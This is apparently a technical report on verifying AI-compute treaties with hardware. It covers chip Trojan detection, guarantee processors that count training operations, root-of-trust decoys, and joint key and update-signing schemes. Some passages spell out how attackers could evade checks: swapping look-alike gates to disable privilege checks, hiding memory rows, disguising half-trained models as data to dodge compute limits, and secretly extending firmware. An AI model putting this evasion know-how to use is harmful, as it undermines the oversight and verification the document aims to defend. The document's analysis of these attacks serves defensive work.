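The team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also had 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, and someone would have to check each one. Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms. At 28 nanometres, a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, according to *Detecting manipulations in microchips* by CASA, the German research cluster behind the study.

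These were good results for small chips of one or two square millimetres. However, a saboteur would not choose cells at random. Pictures of the lowest layer also don't show the wiring above it, so a Trojan that only moved wires could go undetected.

### Gates that look alike

Puschner and colleagues suggested that better images might have revealed the three missed changes. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out. They combined up to 50 images of each cell type, which removed most of the noise, and recorded the positions of its vias. They then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the fraction of vias that line up. For example, a pair scores 0.75 if 12 of the 16 vias line up.

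Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. It also cut the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91. It did much worse on the 65-nanometre chip, where it misclassified bright spots as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six in 2023.

But some gates have identical vias. Dorschel and colleagues found five such pairs in the 28-nanometre cell library and one each at 90 and 40 nanometres. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. Most of the pairs are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which repeats its input, and an inverter, which reverses it. A sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places.

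An attacker could use such pairs to disable a processor's privilege checks. Dorschel and colleagues laid out an Ibex core, the processor in OpenTitan, and found that two exchanges were enough at 28 nanometres and three at 65. The exchanges need no change to the wiring. Every program on the altered core has the highest privilege, so ordinary software can read keys, and the memory protection that Keystone relies on no longer works. The researchers didn't manufacture the altered chips. A simple test would expose this Trojan, because any forbidden memory access would succeed. A version that stayed inactive until triggered would need considerably more cells.

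The remedy is to stop the design software from using the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues did this, the 28-nanometre chip grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer match any cell in the design. Designers have to impose the ban before they make the layout, so it cannot help with existing chips. It also does nothing against changes to the doping. Microscopes can detect those, but imaging a whole chip well enough would be expensive and difficult.

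### Infrared inspection

Other methods leave the chip intact. X-rays can produce a three-dimensional image, but high resolution requires a particle accelerator. Huang's infrared method needs only a modified microscope camera. Silicon is transparent to short-wave infrared light and metal is not, so a camera pointed at the back of a bare chip captures the pattern of the lowest metal layer. The image shows roughly where the logic and memory are, but not individual transistors or the wiring higher up.

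Counting the memory blocks this way can rule out an extra block, but an attacker might enlarge a block that belongs there. In May 2026, Huang examined this possibility on bunniestudios, using the 22-nanometre Baochip-1x. One of its blocks stores 1,024 words of 32 bits. The image shows 32 column circuits, one for each bit of a word, so a wider memory would be obvious. The rows are too fine to see. Each column circuit serves four bits in a row, so a row holds 128 bits and the block has 256 rows. One hidden row would add 16 bytes, enough for a copy of a common type of encryption key.

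An attacker who can order only the foundry's standard memory blocks would need a larger address decoder to add that row, because 256 rows already use all of the existing one, and the larger decoder would be visible. An attacker inside the foundry could build a custom block. Huang thinks infrared inspection would certainly reveal this on an older process and probably at 22 nanometres, but he can't rule out a design clever enough to escape detection. Inspection reduces the amount of memory an attacker could hide from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes, and the attacker must also hide the logic that uses it.

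Infrared imaging would not reveal the two swapped gates in the Ibex core. Flashbots therefore proposes designing chips so that any useful Trojan has to be large, for example by repeating a calculation in several places. Nobody has yet proved a minimum size for such a Trojan. The camera also needs a clear view of the back of the chip, which rules out some protective coatings and meshes until after the inspection.

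Published RTL makes other non-destructive tests possible. Huang suggests feeding random inputs to the chip and to a simulation of it, then comparing the results. Testers could also run one block at increasing speeds until it fails. Extra circuitry slows the signals it is attached to, so the block might fail at a lower speed than expected from the RTL. Both tests limit what a foundry can add unnoticed, though he doesn't claim that either can rule out a backdoor.

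### How many chips to destroy

Suppose a fraction *f* of a large batch contains a Trojan, and inspectors choose *n* chips at random and destroy them. Each sample misses the Trojan with probability 1 − *f*. The probability of catching at least one altered chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* must be roughly 3/*f*. The table assumes that the inspection always recognises an altered chip. The last column is based on the 36 hours that Puschner and colleagues needed to image one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip.

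| Altered chips | Samples for a 95% chance | Time on one microscope |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 weeks |
| 1% | About 300 | 15 months |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 12 years |
| One in a batch of 10,000 | 9,500 | 39 years |

If only one chip in the batch has been altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of the batch that inspectors destroy. Destroying 300 chips out of 10,000 gives a 3% chance, and a 95% chance would require destroying 9,500.

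Imperfect inspection raises the number of samples needed. If the laboratory recognises only half of the altered chips it examines, it needs about 600 samples instead of 300 at *f* = 1%. If the Trojan's gates look identical to the original ones, no number of samples is enough.

Manufacturing makes very rare Trojans harder to produce. A foundry prints all the chips from one set of masks, so a change to every copy on a mask affects every chip, and a single sample could reveal it. A mask covers an area of up to about 26 by 33 millimetres, which fits about 85 copies of a 10-square-millimetre chip. An attacker who changes only one copy still alters about 1.2% of production, and about 250 samples would give a 95% chance of catching it. To alter a smaller share, the attacker would have to use extra masks for a few wafers or swap finished chips later. Huang points out that a swap is easy when different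 chips come in the same standard package. Inspectors could destroy a few hundred samples and also take infrared images of every chip, which would catch a crude swap.

The harm a single altered chip can do depends on its function. If 10,000 devices each count the operations of one AI chip, one false counter hides 0.01% of the work. To hide a tenth, the Prover would need to alter 1,000 devices, and checking 29 devices at random would probably expose the tampering. A single altered chip could hide that much if it adds up all the counts and signs the total, or if it holds a key that all the devices share. The treaty's engineers can avoid both arrangements. Sampling protects the Prover's secrets less well, because one leaking device next to a copy of the model weights might reveal all the weights.

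A single altered chip is also more useful to an attacker who can decide where it goes. Flashbots proposes assigning chips to inspectors and buyers at random. Two states could draw lots after delivery to decide which chips the laboratory destroys and where the others go.

Destructive inspection can also lead to disputes. If the Verifier reports a Trojan, the Prover may claim that the images are fake or come from another chip, and the destroyed chip cannot be checked again. Flashbots warns that someone could frame a manufacturer this way, and suggests microscopes that sign their own images. The states could also inspect chips together and send further samples to a second laboratory. To test the inspectors, Flashbots proposes secretly including some chips that should fail.

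### Making a chip that is easier to check

Older process nodes make inspection easier, and according to Huang's earlier post, designers can get open manufacturing data for processes between 90 and 180 nanometres. He doubts that such a chip would sell, because it would have too little memory for a complete application and be too slow for the newest cryptography. If a fully checkable chip cost $200 and a mostly checkable one cost $5, he expects nearly everybody would buy the cheaper one.

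Two states are unlikely to choose this way. At Huang's hypothetical prices, 100,000 devices would cost $20 million instead of $500,000. The $19.5 million difference is about what he expects it to cost to bring a single 22-nanometre chip to manufacture, and it is very small compared with the price of the AI chips.

The more serious drawback is weaker physical security. Flashbots notes that smaller features make a chip harder to probe and its electromagnetic emissions harder to read. An old process therefore makes the chip easier to inspect before installation, but also easier to attack once it is in the Prover's building. A process of around 40 nanometres might be a reasonable compromise. The blue team found all ten changes at that size with only 15 false alarms, and designers could ban the look-alike cells. There seems to be no open manufacturing data for this process, so the states would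 need the foundry's cooperation.

Open design tools already work at smaller process sizes. In *Open Se Cura*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used them to make parts of an open root of trust on a 16-nanometre process. Using open tools removes the need to trust a closed design program, but the layout may still be secret, since nothing indicates that the foundry's data for this process was open.

If the layout must stay secret, Flashbots suggests that the foundry let a few examiners inspect it. They would confirm that the layout follows from the public netlist and that pictures of a sample chip match the layout. The pictures could then serve as a reference for checking other chips. A single honest examiner could expose a false match, but the foundry would choose the examiners. It also may not want the pictures published.

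Using an FPGA avoids the need for a custom chip. An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose circuits, and its owner loads the design later, so the manufacturer can't know which part of the grid will hold a key. The states could also arrange the design differently on each device. Speed need not be a problem for simple tasks. Huang ran an open RISC-V core on an FPGA at 100 megahertz, the same clock speed as OpenTitan's Earl Grey. However, commercial FPGAs are closed, and a Trojan in the circuit that loads the design could affect anything placed on the chip. The Prover might also replace the design file, so the device would need a trustworthy way to check the file at every start.

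The states could also send observers to watch the chips being made. Observers can compare the file that the foundry receives with the approved layout, follow the masks and wafers, and seal the finished chips. Dorschel and colleagues recommend similar controls as the first line of defence: authenticated files, restricted access and a record of every change. Observers can't see inside the machines, so they might still miss a change in doping. They would also have to follow the chips through testing and packaging at other companies, and foundries guard their methods closely.

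The last option is to avoid relying on any one foundry. Each state has the same RTL manufactured at a foundry it trusts, and both chips receive the same records from the AI hardware. Each chip calculates the total and signs it with its own key, and the Verifier accepts a report only if both signatures are valid and the totals agree. To falsify the result, an attacker would need Trojans in both chips that produce the same wrong total.

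This protects the result even if neither side can inspect the other's chip, but the states have to pay for two layouts and two sets of masks, and either state can stop the reports by making its chip give a different result. Comparing results doesn't protect secrets. Each chip processes the records and could leak them, so the Prover would have to control everything the Verifier's chip sends out. The comparison also can't detect a flaw in the shared RTL, because both chips would produce the same wrong result. To guard against that, two teams would have to write separate designs from one specification.

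## The guarantee processor, and how far the open designs meet its requirements

A chip that matches its design and has no backdoors is still useless for verifying a treaty if it cannot observe the AI chip next to it. In the flexHEG proposal of Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processor does this observing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works out the engineering, names OpenTitan as a possible starting point, and lists what the finished processor would need, so we can estimate how far the open designs fall short.

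### Where the processor could sit

Most advanced AI models train on graphics processing units (GPUs). A guarantee processor could observe a GPU from several places.

| Position | What the processor could see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On the GPU's own die | Almost everything, including memory | The GPU's maker has to cooperate, and a new design takes years |
| On a chiplet, a separate piece of silicon in the same package | Data entering and leaving the GPU | Very high speeds and a redesigned package |
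| Inside the GPU's memory stacks | The model and its intermediate results | Memory makers are only starting to add processors |
| In the network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly GPU memory | Traffic of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) or more |
| On the server's management board | Power use, and possibly GPU memory | The main flow of data goes elsewhere |

Nvidia's GPUs already contain 10 to 40 small RISC-V processors, and new firmware could let some of them serve as the guarantee processor. That would be much quicker than making new hardware, but these processors are part of a closed chip that outsiders can't easily audit.

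The position also affects how easily the Prover could deceive the processor. A management board has to request data through other components, and a skilled attacker could make those components return false data. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an "interlock", which all data and instructions must pass through to reach the GPU. The interlock's designers can treat the GPU as a black box, so they need less information from its maker.

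The disadvantage of an interlock is the speed it requires. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the GPU's own, respectively. The network card is therefore the easiest place for an interlock, because it handles the least traffic. The card can also be replaced, as Amazon already does by putting its own cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks.

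However, a network card cannot monitor the traffic between GPUs in the same rack, and racks are becoming very powerful. AMD's Helios rack links 72 GPUs with a combined peak of 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in a 4-bit number format. At that speed, a single rack would reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations in 40 days. It would take longer in practice, because training is well below peak speed and often uses more precise numbers. One solution is to attribute all of a rack's operations to every model that leaves it. This would overcount if the rack had trained two models, but would not undercount.

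### Counting one training run across many devices

Each guarantee processor first needs a count for its own GPU. It could read the GPU's performance counters, estimate the count from power use, or analyse the kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. Petrie and Aarne then combine the counts as follows.

1. The operator switches the GPU off long enough to clear its memory. The guarantee processor opens a new session with a count of zero.
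2. Whenever the GPU sends data to another GPU, its guarantee processor attaches a log. The log lists every session that could have influenced the data and the operations each session has performed.
3. The receiving processor copies any sessions that are missing from its own log. If both logs contain the same session, it keeps the higher count.
4. When a model leaves the cluster, the processor adds up the log and signs the result.

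A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. B would then report a total of 3,000. If A added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. The log instead records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B.

An entry takes about 29 bytes, so a log for a million GPUs is about 30 megabytes. This is small compared with the data GPUs exchange, but OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip has only 128 KiB of working memory, which could hold about 4,500 entries if it stored nothing else. Larger clusters would need other devices to summarise groups of entries.

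The Prover could also try to evade the limit on operations per run by stopping a run just below it, exporting the half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data and publish its hash, or the devices could accept only data that is several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and nine delays, or more than two years.

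This method assumes that each local count is correct. For stronger evidence, Petrie and Aarne propose that the Prover's software declare every operation and that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample. They would like the processor to be as powerful as one of the 192 identical computing units in a Blackwell GPU, the Nvidia generation after the H100. They estimate that a GPU runs about ten kernels a second, so the processor could repeat about 4,500 a day if the kernels were similar in size. If one declaration in a thousand were false, it would have a 99% chance of catching one within a day.

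The timing is harder because the processor has to read the inputs before the GPU overwrites them, without slowing the GPU down. Petrie and Aarne recommend a major research effort on this method and, for early devices, simpler checks.

### The requirements and the open designs

The table compares the main requirements with the designs from the earlier sections. Keystone is software, and CHERIoT-Ibex is a processor core, so some entries depend on the chip that a manufacturer builds around them.

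| Requirement | OpenTitan (Earl Grey) | Keystone and Sanctum | CHERI (CHERIoT-Ibex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at 800 Gb/s | 0.18 Gb/s with masking, 0.8 without | No dedicated hardware | Depends on the chip |
| Computing power near 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU | Less than 1/100,000 of this | Depends on the processor; tested chips were far slower | Far slower |
| Secure boot | Yes, in production | Needs a hardware root of trust | Needs a separate root of trust |
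| Lockstep processors | Yes | No | Not part of CHERI |
| Secure clock | Timers, but no battery-backed clock | Not included | Not included |
| Months of log storage | 1 MiB of flash | The server's disks, which the Prover controls | Depends on the chip |
| Access to GPU memory | No | Not included | Not included |
| Protection from software flaws | Basic memory protection | Isolates whole programs | Isolates parts of a program and stops many memory errors |

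Encryption speed is the easiest gap to calculate. According to OpenTitan's *AES HWIP Technical Specification*, the encryption circuit needs 72 clock cycles for each 16-byte block when it uses a 256-bit key and masking, the defence against power measurements. Without masking it needs 16 cycles. A block is 128 bits, so at 100 megahertz the speeds are

- with masking: 100,000,000 ÷ 72 × 128 ≈ 178 million bits a second
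- without masking: 100,000,000 ÷ 16 × 128 = 800 million bits a second.

A speed of 800 Gb/s is 4,500 times the first figure and 1,000 times the second. In practice the gap would be larger, because software also has to move data in and out of the circuit. The requirement is also growing. AMD's MI455X, the GPU in the Helios rack, supports up to three 800 Gb/s network cards, and encrypting all their traffic would take 13,500 times the masked speed.

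OpenTitan's engineers chose a slow circuit because a root of trust rarely encrypts much data. The *Theory of Operation* explains that the circuit works through each block in repeated rounds, which saves area but makes it slower. A faster design is possible because AES-GCM, the form of encryption Petrie and Aarne recommend, can process many blocks in parallel. A circuit that finished one block per cycle at one gigahertz would reach 128 Gb/s, so seven of them would be enough for one network card. Commercial cards already encrypt at this speed. The states would need an open version that both had checked, and masking would make it considerably larger.

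Alternatively, OpenTitan could control a commercial encryption engine. It would agree on keys with other devices and load them into the engine. OpenTitan is already fast enough for this because each key can protect a large amount of data. But the closed engine would handle all the Prover's data, and a backdoor in it could leak the keys.

The gap in computing power looks even larger, but it may matter less. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and 1/192 of that is about 10¹³. Earl Grey's processor executes at most 10⁸ instructions a second, so it would take more than three weeks to repeat one full kernel. It could instead check a few numbers from each result. Computing one number in a large matrix multiplication might take 20,000 operations, and Earl Grey could perhaps recompute a hundred such numbers a second. That would be ten per kernel, enough to detect a result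 that was mostly false.

To do this, it would need the inputs, but Earl Grey has no connection that can read a GPU's memory. This is probably a more serious limitation than its slow processor. Adding such a connection would require new circuits and give the Prover's attackers a new way in.

The problem of storing logs is easier to solve. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a detailed record of a GPU's operations grows by about 10 kilobytes a second. At that rate, the record would fill Earl Grey's flash memory in less than two minutes and reach 78 gigabytes in 90 days. The device could keep the record on an ordinary storage chip and only a hash of it in protected memory. The Prover could still delete the record, but could not change it unnoticed.

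A device that loses track of time when the power is off can't by itself enforce rules that involve time, such as the three-month delay on incoming data. It would need a battery to keep its clock running or a signed time from a source that both states accept.

A complete guarantee processor could combine several of these designs. OpenTitan would handle start-up and keys, and a CHERI core would keep the Prover's and Verifier's programs apart. But the fast encryption and the connection to the GPU would still require much new design work.

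### The decoy problem

Suppose a manufacturer includes a genuine OpenTitan block in a closed GPU. Inspectors confirm that the block matches the published RTL and receive valid attestation reports from it. The GPU might still boot from a second, hidden memory, in which case OpenTitan would be measuring firmware that never runs.

This is the decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about, and it affects every proposal to put an open root of trust inside a closed chip. The Verifier would need evidence of at least three things:

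- The GPU's processors cannot start until the root of trust allows it.
- The firmware that the root of trust measures is the firmware they run.
- Nobody can load other code later, for example through a debug connection.

All of these depend on wiring in the closed part of the chip. A simple test is to give the root of trust unapproved firmware and see whether the GPU refuses to start. This would catch a decoy with no connection to the GPU, but not a GPU that normally obeys the root of trust and ignores it after a secret signal. To rule that out, inspectors would have to trace the connections through a leading-edge chip and see much of the manufacturer's design.

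Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-center chips, is a good test case because major AI chip companies support it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project. *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, describes a block for processors, GPUs and storage drives, with public RTL and firmware.

In its documented boot process, Caliptra starts at the same time as the host chip's own root of trust. Caliptra creates an identity and a chain of keys using DICE, the standard that OpenTitan also follows. The host's root of trust then sends measurements of the chip's firmware to Caliptra, which can include them in a signed report. The signature therefore proves that Caliptra received certain measurements, but not that they were true. If the host's root of trust is closed and malicious, Caliptra could sign a false report even while working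 correctly.

Version 2 narrows this gap by adding a small controller that runs firmware specific to the host chip. Caliptra loads this firmware itself, so the Verifier no longer has to rely on another component to measure it. But the connections from the controller to the rest of the GPU are still the manufacturer's own work, so the decoy problem remains, one step further into the chip.

Even with a perfect connection, Caliptra would attest only to the chip's identity and firmware. It doesn't count operations or inspect training data, so firmware elsewhere on the GPU would have to do that.

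It is unclear which AI chips contain Caliptra. ABI Research, a market analysis firm, wrote after the release of version 2.1 in October 2025 that cloud companies were increasingly adopting it. But no vendor had announced a specific product line, and the firm expected progress to speed up in 2026. AMD's white paper on the MI455X describes a root of trust that supports SPDM, a standard for exchanging attestation messages. This is consistent with Caliptra but doesn't establish that the GPU contains it. Nvidia helped found Caliptra but uses a proprietary root of trust in each of its chip families. A Verifier would therefore need confirmation that each GPU model contains Caliptra.

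An interlock outside the GPU makes the decoy problem easier to solve. If all data has to pass through the interlock, disconnecting it should cut off the GPU. Inspectors would still have to look for a second path, but they would be searching circuit boards and cables instead of microscopic wires.

### Built-in devices or external monitors

Baker and colleagues compare security features inside AI chips with two kinds of external device. Network taps copy data travelling between chips or servers, and analog sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues treat the flexHEG as closely related to a network tap.

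Built-in features have the best view because they can observe the code and data directly. But the same chip must then be both fast and secure, and manufacturers usually prioritize speed. These features have a mixed record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's roots of trust and confidential-computing products, which include enclaves. Replacing chips that have a permanent flaw would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

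External devices can work with existing GPUs, and the states can replace a faulty device without discarding the GPU. The devices can also use older chips, which are easier to inspect.

A network tap that collects 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Computers that both states had secured could then repeat some of the sampled work. The hardest part is determining from the samples whether the cluster ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

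Encryption inside data centers protects models from theft, but it also makes taps less useful, because a tap on an encrypted link records only scrambled data. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. AMD offers optional encryption on the links between its GPUs. To make the recorded data readable, the Prover could disclose the keys to computers under its supervision or turn encryption off. A guarantee processor that managed the keys would avoid the problem of scrambled data, which is a strong argument for building one into the network card.

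Analog sensors don't need to read the data. If GPUs use much more power than the declared work requires, the Prover may be hiding other work. But the Prover could exaggerate how much computing the declared work takes, so the Verifier would have to repeat parts of it on trusted computers. Power readings alone can't show whether an operation was part of training or ordinary use of a finished model.

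The open designs are much better suited to sensors than to interlocks. A power meter that takes a thousand 4-byte readings a second produces only 4 kilobytes of data per second. An Earl Grey chip could easily encrypt this data, and could also sign regular summaries of it. A first treaty could combine such meters with taps that sample network traffic, so that the Prover would have to make two independent records agree. The software to interpret these records is less ready than the chip that would sign them.

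### Effort, money and the 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of a flexHEG into four projects, with the following estimates.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure from existing methods | 2–10 |
| Study of existing network cards and processors | 2–4 |
| Open guarantee processor block | 10–40 |
| Language for describing GPU work, and checks on it | About 20 |
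| Tools that translate GPU programs into this language | About 4 |
| Basic treaty checks, such as counting operations | 4 |
| More sophisticated checks | 10 or more |

The total is about 42 person-years for a basic system and about 90 at the upper end. The estimated cost of a major programme is between $10 million and $100 million. An essay from IFP, a think tank, recommends spending three years and about $30 million on a mature prototype, which industry would then turn into a product.

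That budget looks tight if the programme has to manufacture its own chip. Andrew Huang estimates that bringing a 22-nanometre chip to manufacture would cost nearly $20 million, about two-thirds of the budget. The prototype could instead run on an FPGA or a modified commercial network card.

Known funding is smaller still. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general. Some such funding goes to other goals. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* is a call for proposals for a prototype that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to messages from known servers. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes GUARD, a project to build a secure GPU prototype, but for small devices outside data centers. GUARD might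 produce useful technology, though probably not a design that a rival state could audit.

Prototypes are also at an early stage. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reported that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. It was a starting point for other researchers and was not designed to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could take high-resolution power measurements, but it is unclear how far the work has advanced since then. The clearest progress in 2026 has come from commercial GPU makers. In early 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet work across several servers. Vera Rubin now extends it to a whole rack, though this is a closed system from one vendor.

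Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies are building many large data centers between 2025 and 2030 and may use them for years afterwards. By their own estimates, this was optimistic. If integration proves easy, they expect deployment within two to four years, using new firmware or added devices. If it proves hard, GPU makers would need one to four years to change their designs, and older GPUs would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work started now, the easy route would lead to deployment between late 2028 and late 2030, and the hard route would end between 2030 and 2034.

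OpenTitan's history suggests a similar date for a custom chip. Twenty engineers could complete 10 to 40 person-years of design in six months to two years. If manufacturing and testing then took as long as they did for OpenTitan, the first products would appear between 2030 and late 2031. An open guarantee processor will therefore almost certainly miss the 2027 target. By the end of that year, states could more realistically have pilot installations of signed power meters and sampling network taps, if someone starts building them soon.

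## Keys, updates and tampering when the inspected state holds the device

Even a power meter that only signs its readings needs a private key, which must stay secret no matter how open the design is. The meter also stays for years in the Prover's building, where the Prover's engineers can work on it undisturbed.

### Where the private key comes from

The simplest method is to generate the key outside the chip and load it at the factory. A hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device for storing keys, usually does this. Whoever runs the HSM could keep a copy of every key. In a provisioning document, OpenTitan's engineers trust neither the foundry nor the packaging company with a chip's secrets. Apart from the chip, they trust only one machine on the factory floor, which is connected to an HSM. They also assume that the foundry and the packaging company won't collude to defeat the check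 that a chip is genuine. This assumption is reasonable for two separate businesses, but a government could order both to cooperate.

A chip can also generate its own key from electrical noise and never output it. Nobody then has a copy, unless the manufacturer built the noise source to follow a secret formula. When an OpenTitan chip gets a new owner, it generates a new random secret that the previous owner can't know. But the Silicon Creator, the company that sets up the chip at manufacture, provisions the root secrets behind its first attestation key.

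A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives the key from tiny differences between chips, such as the pattern of ones and zeros a block of memory holds when it powers on. The chip rebuilds the key whenever it is needed, so scanning a switched-off chip doesn't reveal it. No one should end up with a copy, although a malicious circuit could reveal the key during factory testing. Petrie and Aarne point out that the key still passes through ordinary wires and registers while the chip is using it, and an attacker with good equipment might read it there.

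Keeping the key inside the chip protects against copying, but not against a dishonest certifier. The Verifier accepts a public key because somebody has certified that it belongs to a genuine device. A dishonest certifier can create a new key pair on a laptop, certify that the public key belongs to a genuine device, and sign whatever it likes with the private key.

### A joint key ceremony

Two states could address both problems by creating the keys together, after the laboratory has checked its sample of the chips.

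1. Each state loads a secret random number into the chip over a connection that the other state can't observe.
2. The chip combines the two numbers with its own noise: seed = hash(noise ‖ A's number ‖ B's number). It derives its key pair from the seed.
3. The chip outputs only the public key. Both states record it next to the chip's unique identifier and sign a certificate for it.
4. From then on, the Verifier accepts reports only from keys that both states have certified.

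Even if state A built the chip and can predict its noise, it can't compute the seed without B's number. B can't compute it either, because it has neither A's number nor the noise. The method fails if a Trojan makes the chip ignore the two numbers, so it doesn't replace inspection. For the last two steps, Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar, in which every party that monitors manufacturing publishes its own list of device keys and outsiders check that the lists agree.

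If a device's key leaks, the Verifier can remove it from the list, and the Verifier's software will then reject it. Revoking a key that signs firmware is harder, because every device has to stop accepting it. Baker and colleagues think such revocation is necessary when the parties don't trust the chip's designer, who normally keeps the authority to sign updates. Earl Grey's design allows a signing key to be revoked even in chips already in use, but OpenTitan describes this as protection only for chips made after the theft is discovered. To protect older chips, someone would have to deliver the revocation to each one while the Prover holds it.

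Revocation also depends on noticing that a key has been stolen, and a Prover that has extracted a key from its own device won't report it. The states could create new device keys at every inspection, so a stolen key would work only until the next one.

### Two signatures out of three

The program that counts operations will need updates, and neither state can let the other approve them alone. Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* parties have signed it. Their companion report on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), adds that the parties' public keys would go into the device during assembly.

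Suppose the parties are state A, state B and a neutral body, N, and that an update needs signatures from two of them. The device hashes the update, checks each signature against the hash, and counts each listed party at most once.

| Who signs | Result |
|---|---|
| A and B | The device installs the update, even if N objects |
| A and N | The device installs the update, even if B objects |
| A, twice | The device rejects the update |
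| A alone, because B and N refuse | Deadlock: the old version stays |
| A, using a key stolen from N | The device installs the update |

In general, *k* parties can force an update and *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. Under a two-of-three rule, any two parties can force or block an update, so neither state has a veto. B would reject this rule if it suspected that A had influence over N. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one the other parties could agree on a rule that slows down AI chips used mainly by one state.

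If both states have a veto, however, every update needs signatures from both A and B, so the neutral body N's signature is either unnecessary or a third veto.

A veto also makes deadlock more likely. Deadlock is a mild problem for a device that only produces reports, since the device can keep running the old version and the Verifier can decide whether to accept that version. But the old version may have a security flaw, and a state that has learned to exploit the flaw has good reason to block the fix.

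Deadlock is more dangerous if the device can also disable the AI chip. To stop anyone from avoiding new rules, Aarne and Petrie would have each version expire after, say, three months. One state could then shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. They therefore suggest letting fewer parties extend the current version, but this creates an opportunity to cheat. A could publicly sign a stricter version, secretly sign an extension of the old one, and keep running the old one in some of its data centers. Attestation would reveal the version on each device, except on those that A claims to have lost. Keeping each party's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs would also prevent conflicting approvals. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

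The two states could also combine the rules, so that both A and B must approve a new version but any two of the three parties can approve an extension. A alone could then not secretly extend an old version. It also couldn't shut down B's chips alone, because B and N could extend the current version. If A and N colluded, they couldn't install anything new, but they could refuse an extension, so B would still take a risk by accepting a device that can disable its AI chips.

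### Whether OpenTitan could enforce the rule

Earl Grey has no built-in way to count signatures from several owners, because a single owner key signs the configuration. The draft specification for ownership transfer suggests that an owner might keep this key in an offline HSM and require several parties to approve its use. The chip would receive only one signature, which wouldn't show whether every party had approved. Whoever built the HSM might also have left a way to bypass the approval requirement.

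A threshold signature would avoid relying on one HSM. Each party holds a share of the key, and any two parties can together produce one ordinary signature without putting the whole key in one place. Cryptographers have methods for doing this with ECDSA, the scheme used to sign OpenTitan's ownership commands. It is much harder with hash-based schemes such as SLH-DSA.

The states could also put the rule into the owner's bootloader. This small program would contain the three public keys and start the counting program only if two signatures were valid. Its hash appears in the attestation certificates, so the Verifier would notice if somebody replaced it. This is the most practical option for a first device because it requires new software but no new circuits.

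None of these methods restrains the Silicon Creator. It can't unlock a chip that has an owner, but it can sign a new version of ROM_EXT, the code that enforces ownership, and that version could ignore the owner's wishes. Giving each state one of the four key slots for ROM_EXT signatures wouldn't help, because the ROM accepts a valid signature made with any of the four keys.

The ROM supports two signature schemes, so it may be possible to require both states to approve every ROM_EXT. The manufacturer would turn on the SLH-DSA check, and A would hold the only ECDSA key and B the only SLH-DSA key. OpenTitan's design lets the manufacturer load different root keys for different products, so the states could order chips with these keys. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could use the remaining key slots, and the arrangement would work only while both signature schemes remained secure.

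### Signature schemes fixed in ROM

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether ECDSA is one of them. A treaty's engineers would have to plan for that possibility, because Earl Grey relies on ECDSA in several places.

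| Function | Scheme | If somebody could forge ECDSA signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Checking ROM_EXT | ECDSA, and SLH-DSA if the manufacturer turned it on | Safe with SLH-DSA on; otherwise the chip could run false code |
| Ownership commands | ECDSA | An attacker could take over the chip |
| Attestation | Probably ECDSA | An attacker could forge reports without touching the chip |

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. They can do this by changing software, but changing a chip's ROM requires a new chip, which could take years.

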